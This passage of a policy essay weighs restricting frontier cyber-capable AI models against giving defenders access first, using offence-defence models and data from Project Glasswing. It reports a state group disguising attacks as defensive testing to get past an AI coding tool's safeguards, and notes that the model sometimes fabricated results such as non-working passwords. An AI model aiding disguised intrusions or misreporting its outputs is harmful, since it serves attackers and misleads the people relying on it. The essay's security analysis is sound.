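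Attackers who couldn't get round the safeguards had to wait for open weights, which took longer. The last row is a projection, and AISI warned that the gap it measured doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made. Kimi K3 failed to write a single complete exploit, which suggests that open models may take longer to gain this ability than the network test would imply.

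All but the longest of these figures are shorter than the six months that Anthropic gave as its lower estimate. The restriction did keep a capability from attackers, but only for about three months.

### Which attackers have to wait

A restriction should work best against criminals and lone attackers, who rent their tools and can't train a frontier model. But they can do a lot with the AI tools already on sale. In its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group reported finding, for the first time, attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular web-based system administration tool, and well-known criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once.

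Google was highly confident that the criminals had used AI, because the script had long explanatory comments, a textbook layout and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. It didn't identify the model, but didn't think it was Google's own Gemini. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began. The exploit only worked for someone who already had a valid username and password, so it was much less powerful than the chains of exploits that made Mythos notable. Still, the criminals had apparently used AI to find a previously unknown flaw at a time when very few people could use Mythos.

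States have more ways around a restriction, since they can pay skilled hackers, steal models or draw on developers at home. They also use ordinary commercial products when convenient. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. The operators had disguised the work as defensive testing for legitimate security firms. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions.

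Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes fabricated results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output. They relied mostly on open-source hacking tools and automated their use. Restricting Claude Code to governments might have denied the group this particular assistant, but it would also have taken it away from every ordinary programmer. The group would still have had the hacking tools and its own staff.

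By September 2026 the difference between the two kinds of attacker had narrowed. Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group, an activist and several criminals had each sustained attacks on multiple victims that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. ITPro described a criminal who used an AI coding chatbot to plan and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. In Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for misuse, the most dangerous users stood out for how well they organised AI agents and no longer for their technical skill.

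None of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos. Defenders of restriction can fairly take this as a sign that filters and limits on access work. But attackers still did serious damage with weaker models, including stealing more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. Restricting the best model can prevent only the extra harm that the same people would do with it, and nobody has measured that.

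### How much other tools can replace

A model is only one part of an attack, and attackers can improve the rest. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) combined an open model small enough for an ordinary computer (1.2 billion parameters) with conventional tools: programs that search for suspicious patterns in code, a collection of hand-written exploits and a crash detector. The combination found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted in a program. Without the hand-made parts, the model produced no confirmed crash, though it pointed to the right line of code for two of the nine flaws.

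This is weaker evidence against restriction than it first appears, because people had written the parts that contributed most to the result, and planted flaws are far easier to find than new ones in a browser. AgentFlow, a system cited by Riegler and colleagues that automatically redesigns the software around a model, provides stronger evidence. Using an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, two of which were critical. The search took 192 specialised processors seven days. A state or a rich criminal group could easily afford that, but it is well beyond the means of most lone attackers.

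Restricting a model tends to delay attackers longer the fewer other resources they have. Someone with no skills, money or collaborators may have to wait for a capable open model that comes with easy instructions. A major intelligence agency may hardly be delayed at all.

### Whether a few months are worth having

The case for restriction can rest on a short lead. A small number of browsers, operating systems and encryption libraries run on most of the world's computers, and large teams maintain many of them. If those teams get the model first, they can fix the flaws that would do the most damage. Mozilla, for example, said two weeks after the Mythos announcement that it had used the model to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox.

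Three and a half months gives everyone else little time to fix flaws and install the patches. When Anthropic announced Mythos, its disclosure policy allowed 90 days for a fix and generally another 45 for users to install it before the details were published. A flaw reported on 7 April could therefore stay on schedule and not finish that process until 20 August, after public models had passed the April level. By early November, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch, though some of those reports were recent.

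Only around 40 organisations had Mythos in early May, and the White House had urged Anthropic not to add more, according to Axios. Lead time is worth much less to most defenders if they don't have the tool, although they still benefit when someone else fixes the software they use.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying mainly on non-proliferation, the attempt to keep a capability from spreading, to make AI safe. They argue that as models become cheaper to build, enforcement has to reach more people and become more intrusive, and one leak can undo it. They favor resilience, meaning protections that limit the damage whichever model an attacker has. The Stimson Center made a similar argument about Mythos, complaining that guarding models was drawing attention away from patching.

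Most of the evidence on actual attacks supports fixing basic security first. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. Fixing these weaknesses protects a hospital against attackers using Opus, Kimi K3 or Mythos, and the fixes still work when a rival releases a new model. But they take time, and the hospitals with the worst security tend to have the least money for them. A temporary restriction could give hospitals that time, provided someone pays for the improvements. The two policies don't obviously have to compete, since mostly different people guard Anthropic's servers and update hospital computers. They do compete if a government restricts a model and then acts as if that solved the problem.

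Attackers also made progress while the defenders worked. On 30 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people found and exploited flaws. By mid-November, the latest edition of the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers increasingly using teams of AI agents that worked with little supervision. Firefox's maintainers had enough lead time to make hundreds of repairs, but most of the open-source projects on Anthropic's list had no known patch by the time it ran out.

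## Who gains when attackers and defenders share the same tool

When a restriction's lead time runs out, criminals and hospital security teams can use models of about the same strength. Whether the hospital is then safer than before either side had such models depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard attacking is compared with defending, given the tools both sides have.

### From armies to software flaws

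The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from the study of war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that when attacking is easier than defending, states feel more threatened by each other and have more reason to strike first. Later scholars expressed the balance as a ratio of spending. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1.

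Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that that ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border achieves little, because the enemy can go round it. If both countries double their budgets, the wall may cover the whole border, and the defender gains far more than the attacker. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian border uncovered, and the German army exploited the gap.

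Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero-days. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. Attackers who put in effort A find A flaws. Defenders who put in effort D find D flaws, which on average include a fraction D/N of those the attackers found. The attackers can expect to keep

A × (N − D)/N

zero-days. Take a program with ten flaws and two sides that search equally hard. If each side finds one flaw, the attackers keep 0.9 zero-days on average. If each finds five, they keep 2.5. At eight each they are down to 1.6, and at ten each they have none. More searching helps attackers at first and defenders later, and the turning point comes when each side finds half the flaws.

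Nobody knows how many flaws Windows or Linux has, so nobody knows which side of the turning point either system is on. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers would probably never have found the flaws that defenders find, so hunting for flaws protects people very little. His argument fits the early part of the curve, where software has so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one.

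The calculation also assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that a flaw known to both sides is useless to attackers. But attackers can use such a flaw until defenders install the fix. This matters more when both sides have the same model, because they will probably find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours the defender, but if both sides find a flaw at about the same time, attackers can use it for the whole patch delay.

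People also use "balance" to mean several things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several measures, including how tempting it is to attack, how difficult attacks are and how much damage they do. A tool could make attacks more frequent but less damaging, and who gains would then depend on the measure. The paper concludes that the question of which technologies and policies would help defenders matters more than which side is ahead.

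### When publishing helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research reduces misuse. The debate began when OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security, and critics responded with arguments from the same field. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. One of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

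Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers were relying too heavily on this comparison. Publication gives attackers little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't use it. It most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Defenders benefit if the knowledge is new to them, a remedy exists and the remedy is easy to distribute. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Other weaknesses can be harder to fix. Some viruses have no vaccine, and when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

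Unlike a published flaw, a frontier model can look for flaws in any program, including browsers that update themselves overnight and the software in hospital equipment whose manufacturer no longer exists. Releasing the model could therefore make browser users safer and hospital patients less safe.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common argument that withholding research is pointless because somebody else will soon publish it. They suggest asking what rule the whole field should follow, since nobody would ever withhold anything if every researcher reasoned that way. That question is useful to a government that can bind every developer, but less useful to a single company or country whose rivals can ignore the rule.

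### A race for one flaw

A simple model combines these considerations. Suppose attackers find a particular flaw at an average rate of *a* per year, and defenders find it at a rate of *d*. A rate of 0.1 means discovery takes ten years on average. Once defenders find the flaw, the fix takes *t* years to reach the affected systems.

Those systems stay safe only if defenders find the flaw first and attackers then fail to find it during the patch delay. If the two searches are independent, the chance that defenders come first is d/(a + d), and the chance that attackers find nothing in the next t years is e^(−at). Both have to happen, so

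chance that attackers hold the flaw before it is fixed = 1 − [d/(a + d)] × e^(−at)

The rates in the table are invented. They assume that AI makes whoever has it ten times faster at finding the flaw.

| Who has the AI tool | a | d | Risk if fixes take 3 months | Risk if fixes take 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1 | 0.1 | 51% | 59% |
| Both sides | 1 | 1 | 61% | 93% |
| Defenders only | 0.1 | 1 | 11% | 26% |
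| A state that discloses nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 51% | 59% |
| A state that discloses half of what it adds | 0.1 | 0.55 | 17% | 31% |

With a three-month patch delay, giving the tool to both sides raises the risk from 51% to 61%. The whole increase comes from the delay. If patches also arrived ten times faster, in nine days, the risk would return to 51%, because every part of the race would speed up equally. Even instant patching could not bring the risk below 50%, since two equally fast sides each come first half the time.

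Defenders do far better if they alone have the tool, which is the best argument for vetted access. If a state alone has it, the public gains only from what the state discloses, and the first disclosures help the most. A state that passes on a quarter of its extra discoveries reduces the risk from 51% to 25%. Passing on half reduces it to 17%, and passing on everything to 11%.

These figures don't count the state itself as an attacker. But a state that discloses nothing is an attacker to anyone it wants to spy on. For them, a = 1 and d = 0.1, and the chance that somebody hostile gets the flaw before it is fixed is 93%.

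The table is also based on permanent restrictions, whereas the restriction on Mythos gave defenders a lead of about three and a half months. The risk is 61% if attackers and defenders get the tool at the same time, 49% if defenders get it three and a half months earlier, and 29% if they get it a year earlier. But if fixes take two years to arrive, a lead of three and a half months lowers the risk only from 93% to 91%.

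The model leaves out a great deal. A real system has many flaws, and an attacker may need only one. With ten independent flaws, an 11% risk for each means a 70% chance that attackers get hold of at least one in time. Programmers also keep adding flaws, and some do much more damage than others. Attackers who hold a flaw may not use it, because they can't write an exploit or because they fear arrest or retaliation. So the percentages don't predict how often hospitals will suffer break-ins. They do show that the patch delay and the share of flaws disclosed can matter as much as access to the tool.

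### What larger models add

In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) allow for new flaws by treating them as a queue, in which each flaw stays open until somebody patches or exploits it. In one example, five flaws arrive in each unit of time and attackers exploit about two. If AI makes arrivals, patching and attacks all four times faster, the typical number of open flaws and the share that attackers exploit don't change, but attackers exploit four times as many flaws in each unit of time, or about eight. If patching alone fails to speed up, they exploit thirteen.

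This picture is gloomier than Garfinkel and Dafoe's because it rests on a different assumption about new flaws. Yun and colleagues assume flaws keep arriving four times as fast indefinitely, while Garfinkel and Dafoe start with a fixed number, all of which a thorough search can find. AI will eventually run out of flaws to find if it mainly uncovers old mistakes, but it may not if it also helps people write far more faulty software.

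*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice Anthropic faced with Mythos. In its model, each side takes one step a week. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and users take about nine more weeks to install it. The attacker can also compare the patched program with the old one to work out which flaw the patch fixes.

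When both sides move from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos, the modeled frequency of attacks rises by about a quarter, but defenders' losses fall slightly, by 4%, because patches also arrive sooner. Losses are 28% lower when defenders have Mythos and attackers have only the previous model, Opus 4.6, than when both sides have Mythos. Keeping Mythos from everyone gives defenders no such advantage. The estimated best head start for defenders is 24 weeks, about two months longer than the one they actually had with Mythos.

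That figure depends on an assumed cost of delay, and the model has only one AI developer, so no rival can cut the head start short. The success rates are also uncertain, because GPT-5.1 produced them by playing a panel of five security experts. By the panel's estimates, an attacker's average time to get a working exploit fell from about 39 weeks with GPT-4o to 7 with Mythos, while a defender's time to ship a patch fell from about 35 weeks to 10. Defenders therefore go from slightly ahead to slightly behind, largely because the estimates have AI improving more at writing exploits than at writing and testing patches. If that is wrong, sharing the tool would look better for defenders. The case for some head start depends less on the exact estimates. When Landolt and colleagues varied them at random, a head start remained the best choice in 80 to 95% of the trials, depending on the pair of models.

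### Organisations that patch late

In all these models, defenders eventually fix what they find. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that this is much truer of companies like Google than of most organisations. They call the others "trailing-edge" organisations, which have old software, too few security staff and little urgency about updates. A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

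Many of these organisations have escaped attack despite weak security because skilled attackers were scarce and had many easy targets to choose from. A small firm could reasonably guess that it would not be attacked. AI weakens that protection by letting less skilled people attack and letting each attacker take on more victims. The firm also has too little reason to prepare, since its customers bear much of the harm when criminals steal their data.

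The credit agency Equifax shows how a large company can fail to patch a known flaw. On 6 March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. The US government alerted Equifax, and within days its staff patched the systems they knew about, but they missed one old application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May. Equifax took 76 days to notice, and by then the attackers had taken records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, auditors had told the company to automate its patching and keep a complete inventory of its systems.

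Sometimes the organisation can't install a fix because nobody has made one for its equipment. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library, was simple to repair in the library. But industrial control systems and network equipment also contained the library, and their owners had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to test and send out an update, or never got one if the manufacturer had closed down.

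For organisations like these, a published fix can increase the risk of attack before reducing it, because it shows attackers where the flaw is. Murphy and Stone report that one of them used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working only from the flaws' public descriptions and the programs' change histories. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) reports that the gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack has shrunk from ten months to three hours in five years. Organisations take an average of 243 days to patch.

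The simple race assumes that attackers always have to find the flaw themselves, so it understates the danger to late patchers and makes disclosure look better for them than it is. When a state reveals a flaw, people who update promptly become safer, but late patchers may become less safe. Keeping the flaw secret would protect late patchers only until an attacker found it independently.

A few very slow repairs may account for much of the total harm. Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that extremely long repair delays were much more common than a simple random process would produce. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) presents a related model in which attackers attract more attackers. In this model, the flaws that stay open longest can draw so much activity that the average number of exploits per flaw has no upper limit. Real attackers are finite in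 number, but the result suggests that halving the longest delays could do more good than halving the typical one.

Better models for finding flaws or writing patches won't do much about this. Murphy and Stone cite Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software and says vendors fix 96.9% of the flaws it reports within its deadline. Most of the delay comes after the vendor has fixed the flaw. AI could still help organisations that patch late by keeping track of their machines, which might have revealed Equifax's forgotten application, or by spotting intruders on their networks. But someone has to adapt these tools to each organisation's systems, and the organisations with the worst security are the least likely to have staff who can do it.

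How much a restriction on models hurts a defender depends partly on whether companies with access examine the software it uses. A small hospital that can't use a frontier model loses little directly if Microsoft has access and sends it patches automatically, but it loses more if it depends on specialised software that no company with access will examine.

### The long run and the transition

There is a good case that defenders will eventually have the advantage. They choose which software to run, and they can search it for flaws before anyone else has a copy. Google has used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite and had it fixed before the faulty version came out. If developers everywhere did this routinely, attackers would have to search code that an equally good model had already checked. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would have a decisive advantage if defenders could find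 most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers added new ones.

Something similar has happened before, though on a smaller scale. Between 1999 and 2004, self-spreading programs called worms repeatedly infected computers running Microsoft software. Healey puts the cost at over $250 billion in 2025 dollars. One worm, SQL Slammer, had scanned more than 90% of the internet within ten minutes of release. Under pressure from customers and governments, Microsoft took 8,500 employees off new Windows features for two months and trained them to write secure software. Flaws became less common, and attackers had to rely more on deceiving people.

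But defenders had to live through the worms first. Healey, who led an investment bank's response to several of them, expects AI to bring a similar period of widespread attacks, which he calls "years of hell", before any lasting improvement. In the meantime AI will mainly protect the best-funded defenders and the customers of large technology companies. Murphy and Stone also expect checks before release to favour defence in the long run, but most of the software now in use was written without such checks. They don't predict whether there will be fewer flaws overall, because AI may make each line of code safer but produce many more lines.

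These two cases support different access policies. A dangerous transition is a reason to give defenders access first. But developers need the tool to check their software before release, and they work at companies and volunteer projects all over the world. Restricting the tool to states for years would leave most of them checking their code with weaker models than some attackers might have.

Reducing flaws in new software does not protect old equipment. Healey lists home routers, baby monitors, medical devices and industrial machinery among the things that AI defences will probably miss. A device that never receives a fix stays exposed until somebody replaces it, regardless of who is allowed to use the best models. At the rates assumed in the table, attackers would take an average of ten years to find a given flaw in such a device without AI, and one year with it.

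## What happened when selected defenders got access first

In the simple race for one flaw, defenders did far better when only they had the AI tool. Project Glasswing came close to testing this in the spring of 2026, when some of the world's largest software makers had a flaw-finding model that nobody else could buy. Some of the results are public.

### Who got the model and who did not

Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April with eleven launch partners: Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business, the chip and network companies NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. Many had already been using Mythos for several weeks. The partners were to use it to defend their own software and open-source code. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations it did not name, and promised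 up to $100 million of free use. IBM joined in May.

Chinese and Russian companies could not join because Anthropic does not offer its services in either country. Since September 2025, its terms have also barred companies with majority owners there, wherever they operate. Independent researchers did not get access to Mythos either. Most are individuals who search other companies' software for flaws and earn a bounty for each valid report.

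On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration access, but it favours large organisations. A company whose software runs in 30 small hospitals would probably not qualify.

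### What Anthropic found in open-source code

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Outsiders could not check the total because the partners had not yet published most of these flaws.

In Anthropic's own search of open-source software, Mythos had by the same date flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 deserved that rating. One of the real flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website, so that a fake site looked genuine.

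The figures below cover flaws of every severity and come from Anthropic's public dashboard in May and Anthropic's update of it in November.

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

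The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because they omit some patches and many of the reports were recent.

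### The volunteers at the other end

Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious bug that Mythos had found, according to Anthropic, and some asked the company to slow down.

Companies can patch their own code much faster than open-source projects can. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and on coordination between strangers. These customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy.

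Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, got rather little from Mythos. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the programme's results, relays his account from May. He received five "confirmed" flaws, but after hours of checking only one remained, and its severity was low. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 34 published reports to curl in a later batch. The project had rejected 19 of them as not being vulnerabilities, had rated six as low severity and still had nine to assess.

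Anthropic, however, reports a true-positive rate of 94.2%. The two results are compatible. Anthropic's rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had checked, about a sixth of the total, and a flaw counts as real even if someone else had reported it or the maintainer declines to fix it. The later curl reports came through OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings to projects without a human check. Curl has also been examined unusually closely, so it may have had fewer serious flaws left to find.

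Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company skips the review step because it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had enough reviewers for only about 6,000. Projects have to ask for the faster service. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends it to projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, so those with the longest backlogs benefit least.

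Overload also weakens the practice of reporting flaws privately. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving too many to handle privately. That is probably reasonable for minor flaws, but it means attackers can read about them as soon as the maintainers do.

VulnCheck calls the programme a "staggering failure" because Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed. KIberblick checked this and found that 217 is a narrower category than the 629 flaws for which a patch exists. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is neutral. VulnCheck's count of duplicates is more worrying. It rose from two in early September to over 1,600 in November, which VulnCheck takes to mean that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. The jump may partly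 reflect when Anthropic updated its records, but if VulnCheck is right, attackers could be finding these flaws too.

### Partner firms compared with firms that could not join

Mythos may not have caused the growth in reports, since everyone's AI tools were improving in 2026. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, tried to separate Mythos's effect from this general improvement. The study uses the CVE List, an international catalogue that gives each published software flaw a number. The study covers all 176,384 entries from January 2024 to October 2026, and 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. Mosk matched each flaw to the company whose product it affects and, where possible, to whoever found it and to any record of attackers using it.

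The main analysis compares the growth in published flaws at 13 partner firms (the launch partners and IBM) with the growth at 267 Chinese firms, using the six months before and after the launch. If better public tools raised both groups' numbers by the same proportion, that effect cancels out.

The comparison uses Chinese firms because they could never get access and they make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems. Almost any other company might secretly have had the model, since Anthropic did not name the 40 extra organisations it admitted in April or the 150 it added in June. Russian firms were also excluded, but they published only ten flaws in the catalogue during the year, so adding them made no difference.

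The partners' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. The average partner had been publishing 29 flaws a month, and the estimated increase was about 36 more a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that would do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Partners disclosed more memory errors, which AI can confirm by crashing the program, and more mistakes such as missing permission checks, which no automatic test can confirm. Mosk found no effect when the analysis treated the launch as if it had happened a year earlier.

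The flaws the partners published seem to have been mostly new finds rather than a backlog of old reports. The typical time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. The number of published flaws found by the partners' own security teams also rose, from about four per firm each month to 32.

Repairs did not slow down either. Mosk looked at flaws that researchers had reported to software makers through the Zero Day Initiative. Partner firms fixed these at least about as fast as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than 13%. Volunteers and companies that package Linux for users also kept pace, typically shipping a fix within a day of publication. But these measures include only published flaws. The estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms, whereas Anthropic's partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws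 by late May. These companies could have a long repair queue that doesn't appear in the catalogue.

Outside researchers appear to have shifted from partner firms' code to other companies' code. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had received credit for a flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on partner firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, compared with researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China, and they were no more likely to stop work altogether. If this holds up, some of the benefit reached software whose makers had no access. The evidence is thin, though, because the decline had partly begun before the launch, and even these specialists each reported only about one fewer flaw in partner firms' code every two years.

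### How much of the rise was due to Mythos

The 120% figure probably overstates what Mythos itself added. Chinese firms were barred from every Anthropic model, including Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on general sale elsewhere since February. When Mosk accounted for Opus 4.6 separately, the effect of Mythos fell to about 60%. Some of the later growth may also have come from Fable, the filtered version of Mythos, because the comparison runs to September and anyone outside the barred countries could buy Fable from July.

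Mosk also compared the partners with 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Intel and several banks, stopping in May, before the programme expanded. The increase was about 40%, with weaker statistical evidence. This figure may well be too low, because at least one firm in the comparison group also had the model. Anthropic named Cloudflare in May as a partner that had already found 2,000 bugs with Mythos. Cloudflare published no flaws in the catalogue in April and May, presumably because it could repair its own systems without telling anyone. Counts of published flaws therefore miss some of what defenders gained.

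The credits are another reason for doubt. Flaws credited to outside finders rose from about 18 a month per partner firm to 54, a larger absolute increase than the firms' own teams achieved. Most of that increase came from people with no credits in 2024. The independent researchers among them did not have Mythos, so they may well have been using public models.

The design has limits that better statistics would not remove. Anthropic chose rich companies with large security teams as partners, so the results may not carry over to a small maker of hospital software. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricted what researchers may publish. Mosk found no sign that China tightened these rules around the launch, and Chinese firms published more of their own flaws afterwards, 62 a month compared with 46. But nobody outside China can tell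 whether the authorities withheld others. The catalogue also does not record whether users installed the patches, and attacks depend heavily on that.

### Whether attackers did less damage

Mosk checked the partners' published flaws against two public lists of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. After the launch, a smaller share of the partners' flaws appeared on the lists.

| Share of partner firms' flaws exploited | Against Chinese firms | Against 26 large firms elsewhere |
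|---|---|---|
| Before or on the day of publication | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
| Within a month of publication | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | No clear change |
| Within three months of publication | No clear change | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |

These shares fell by about two thirds, but that doesn't mean attacks fell by as much. If a company publishes 100 flaws and attackers exploit two, the share exploited is 2%. If the company then finds and publishes another 100 that no attacker knew about, the share drops to 1%, but the number of exploited flaws is still two. Something like this appears to have happened, because the number of exploited flaws at partner firms did not change measurably compared with the 26 large firms. A moderate rise or fall might not have shown up in the data, though.

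Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". In the main window, attackers exploited only eight Chinese flaws within three months of publication, compared with 59 at the partner firms, so a handful of cases could change the result. Any real reduction should also take time, because attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used that summer before Mythos existed. So far the evidence supports the modest conclusion that the partners published many more flaws without giving attackers a visible advantage.

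Published software flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group figures in a news report, *Google* (Greig, 2026). Attackers exploited 141 different flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average of exploited flaws rose by about two thirds. Google attributed this rise to quick attacks on serious flaws rather than a flood of new zero-days. Google thought attackers might be using AI to compare old and patched versions of a program.

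Defenders may have only days to patch a flaw once it becomes public. An AI agent belonging to a security firm found one in software from the company BeyondTrust, and the public learned of it in February. Within four days Google saw a group of attackers using it, and five more groups were using it by the end of the week. Only customers who patched at once clearly gained from the discovery.

Google's figures cover the whole industry and have no comparison group, so they can't show whether Glasswing helped. They do show that the partners' record is not typical. Flaws found by AI also tend to be useful to attackers. About half let an attacker run commands remotely on someone else's computer, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

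VulnCheck is less concerned. It traced 442 catalogue entries to Anthropic's discoveries and found that attackers had exploited only two. This is mildly reassuring, but most of Anthropic's discoveries are still private, so attackers can't yet learn from them and nobody yet knows how many they will exploit.

### Defenders first, then everyone else

The policy behind Glasswing is known as differential access. Defenders get a capability before others do, or get a stronger version of it, and use the advantage to fix weaknesses. It differs from a permanent restriction because the developer expects the capability to spread and plans for that.

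Software makers should get access first, because one fix can protect every customer who installs it. Operators of power grids, hospitals and banks should come next, since they have to install those fixes and find the weak points in their own networks. A general release with filters can follow. Anthropic followed roughly this sequence over nine weeks, ending with the public release of Fable.

OpenAI offered two versions of GPT-5.5, a filtered one for the public and a more permissive one for vetted defenders. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which runs alongside Glasswing, similarly switches off some safeguards for security professionals who have shown that their work is legitimate. With this approach, nobody has to wait for the model, and more people get access than did under Glasswing, but its value depends on how well the public version's filters work.

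Neither approach has reached most defenders. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, while Glasswing then had about 200 members. Checking that many applicants by hand would be unworkable.

Early access also does little to get flaws fixed unless somebody pays for the work. At the launch Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners can use the credits to write patches as well as find flaws, but a volunteer with 50 unread reports needs time more than another scan. Anthropic seems to have recognised this, since it said in June that it would shift its support towards disclosing flaws, fixing them and installing the patches.

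### What a state would lose by keeping the model

All 13 firms in Mosk's study are in the private sector. Their advantage was that the people who own the code could use the model directly. They could search source code that outsiders never see, ask the model for a patch and put it into the next release. Many Glasswing partners also used Mythos to check new code for flaws before shipping it, which an intelligence agency can't do for Microsoft from outside.

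A government with exclusive access could still search finished products and report the flaws it found. Anthropic's work on open-source software gives some idea of how that would go, because Anthropic was in much the same position as a government that told maintainers about every flaw. It had a model that most maintainers lacked, wanted them to fix the flaws, and employed outside experts to check its reports. After seven months, it knew of patches for one in eight of the flaws it had reported.

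Large companies would do better than volunteers, but they are also slow to fix flaws that outsiders report. When the Zero Day Initiative sent flaws to the partner firms in the months before they got Mythos, the firms fixed only 28% within 90 days. A government that reported thousands of flaws at once could expect to wait longer, unless it also supplied engineers or money.

State-only access need not exclude these companies entirely, since governments could appoint some of them to act on the state's behalf. A list containing Microsoft, Google and Apple would keep much of the gain that Mosk measured, and would resemble Glasswing with officials choosing the members. The Commerce Department's list of more than 100 organisations for Mythos 5 was already close to this. Makers of software that officials overlooked or did not think important enough would lose out.

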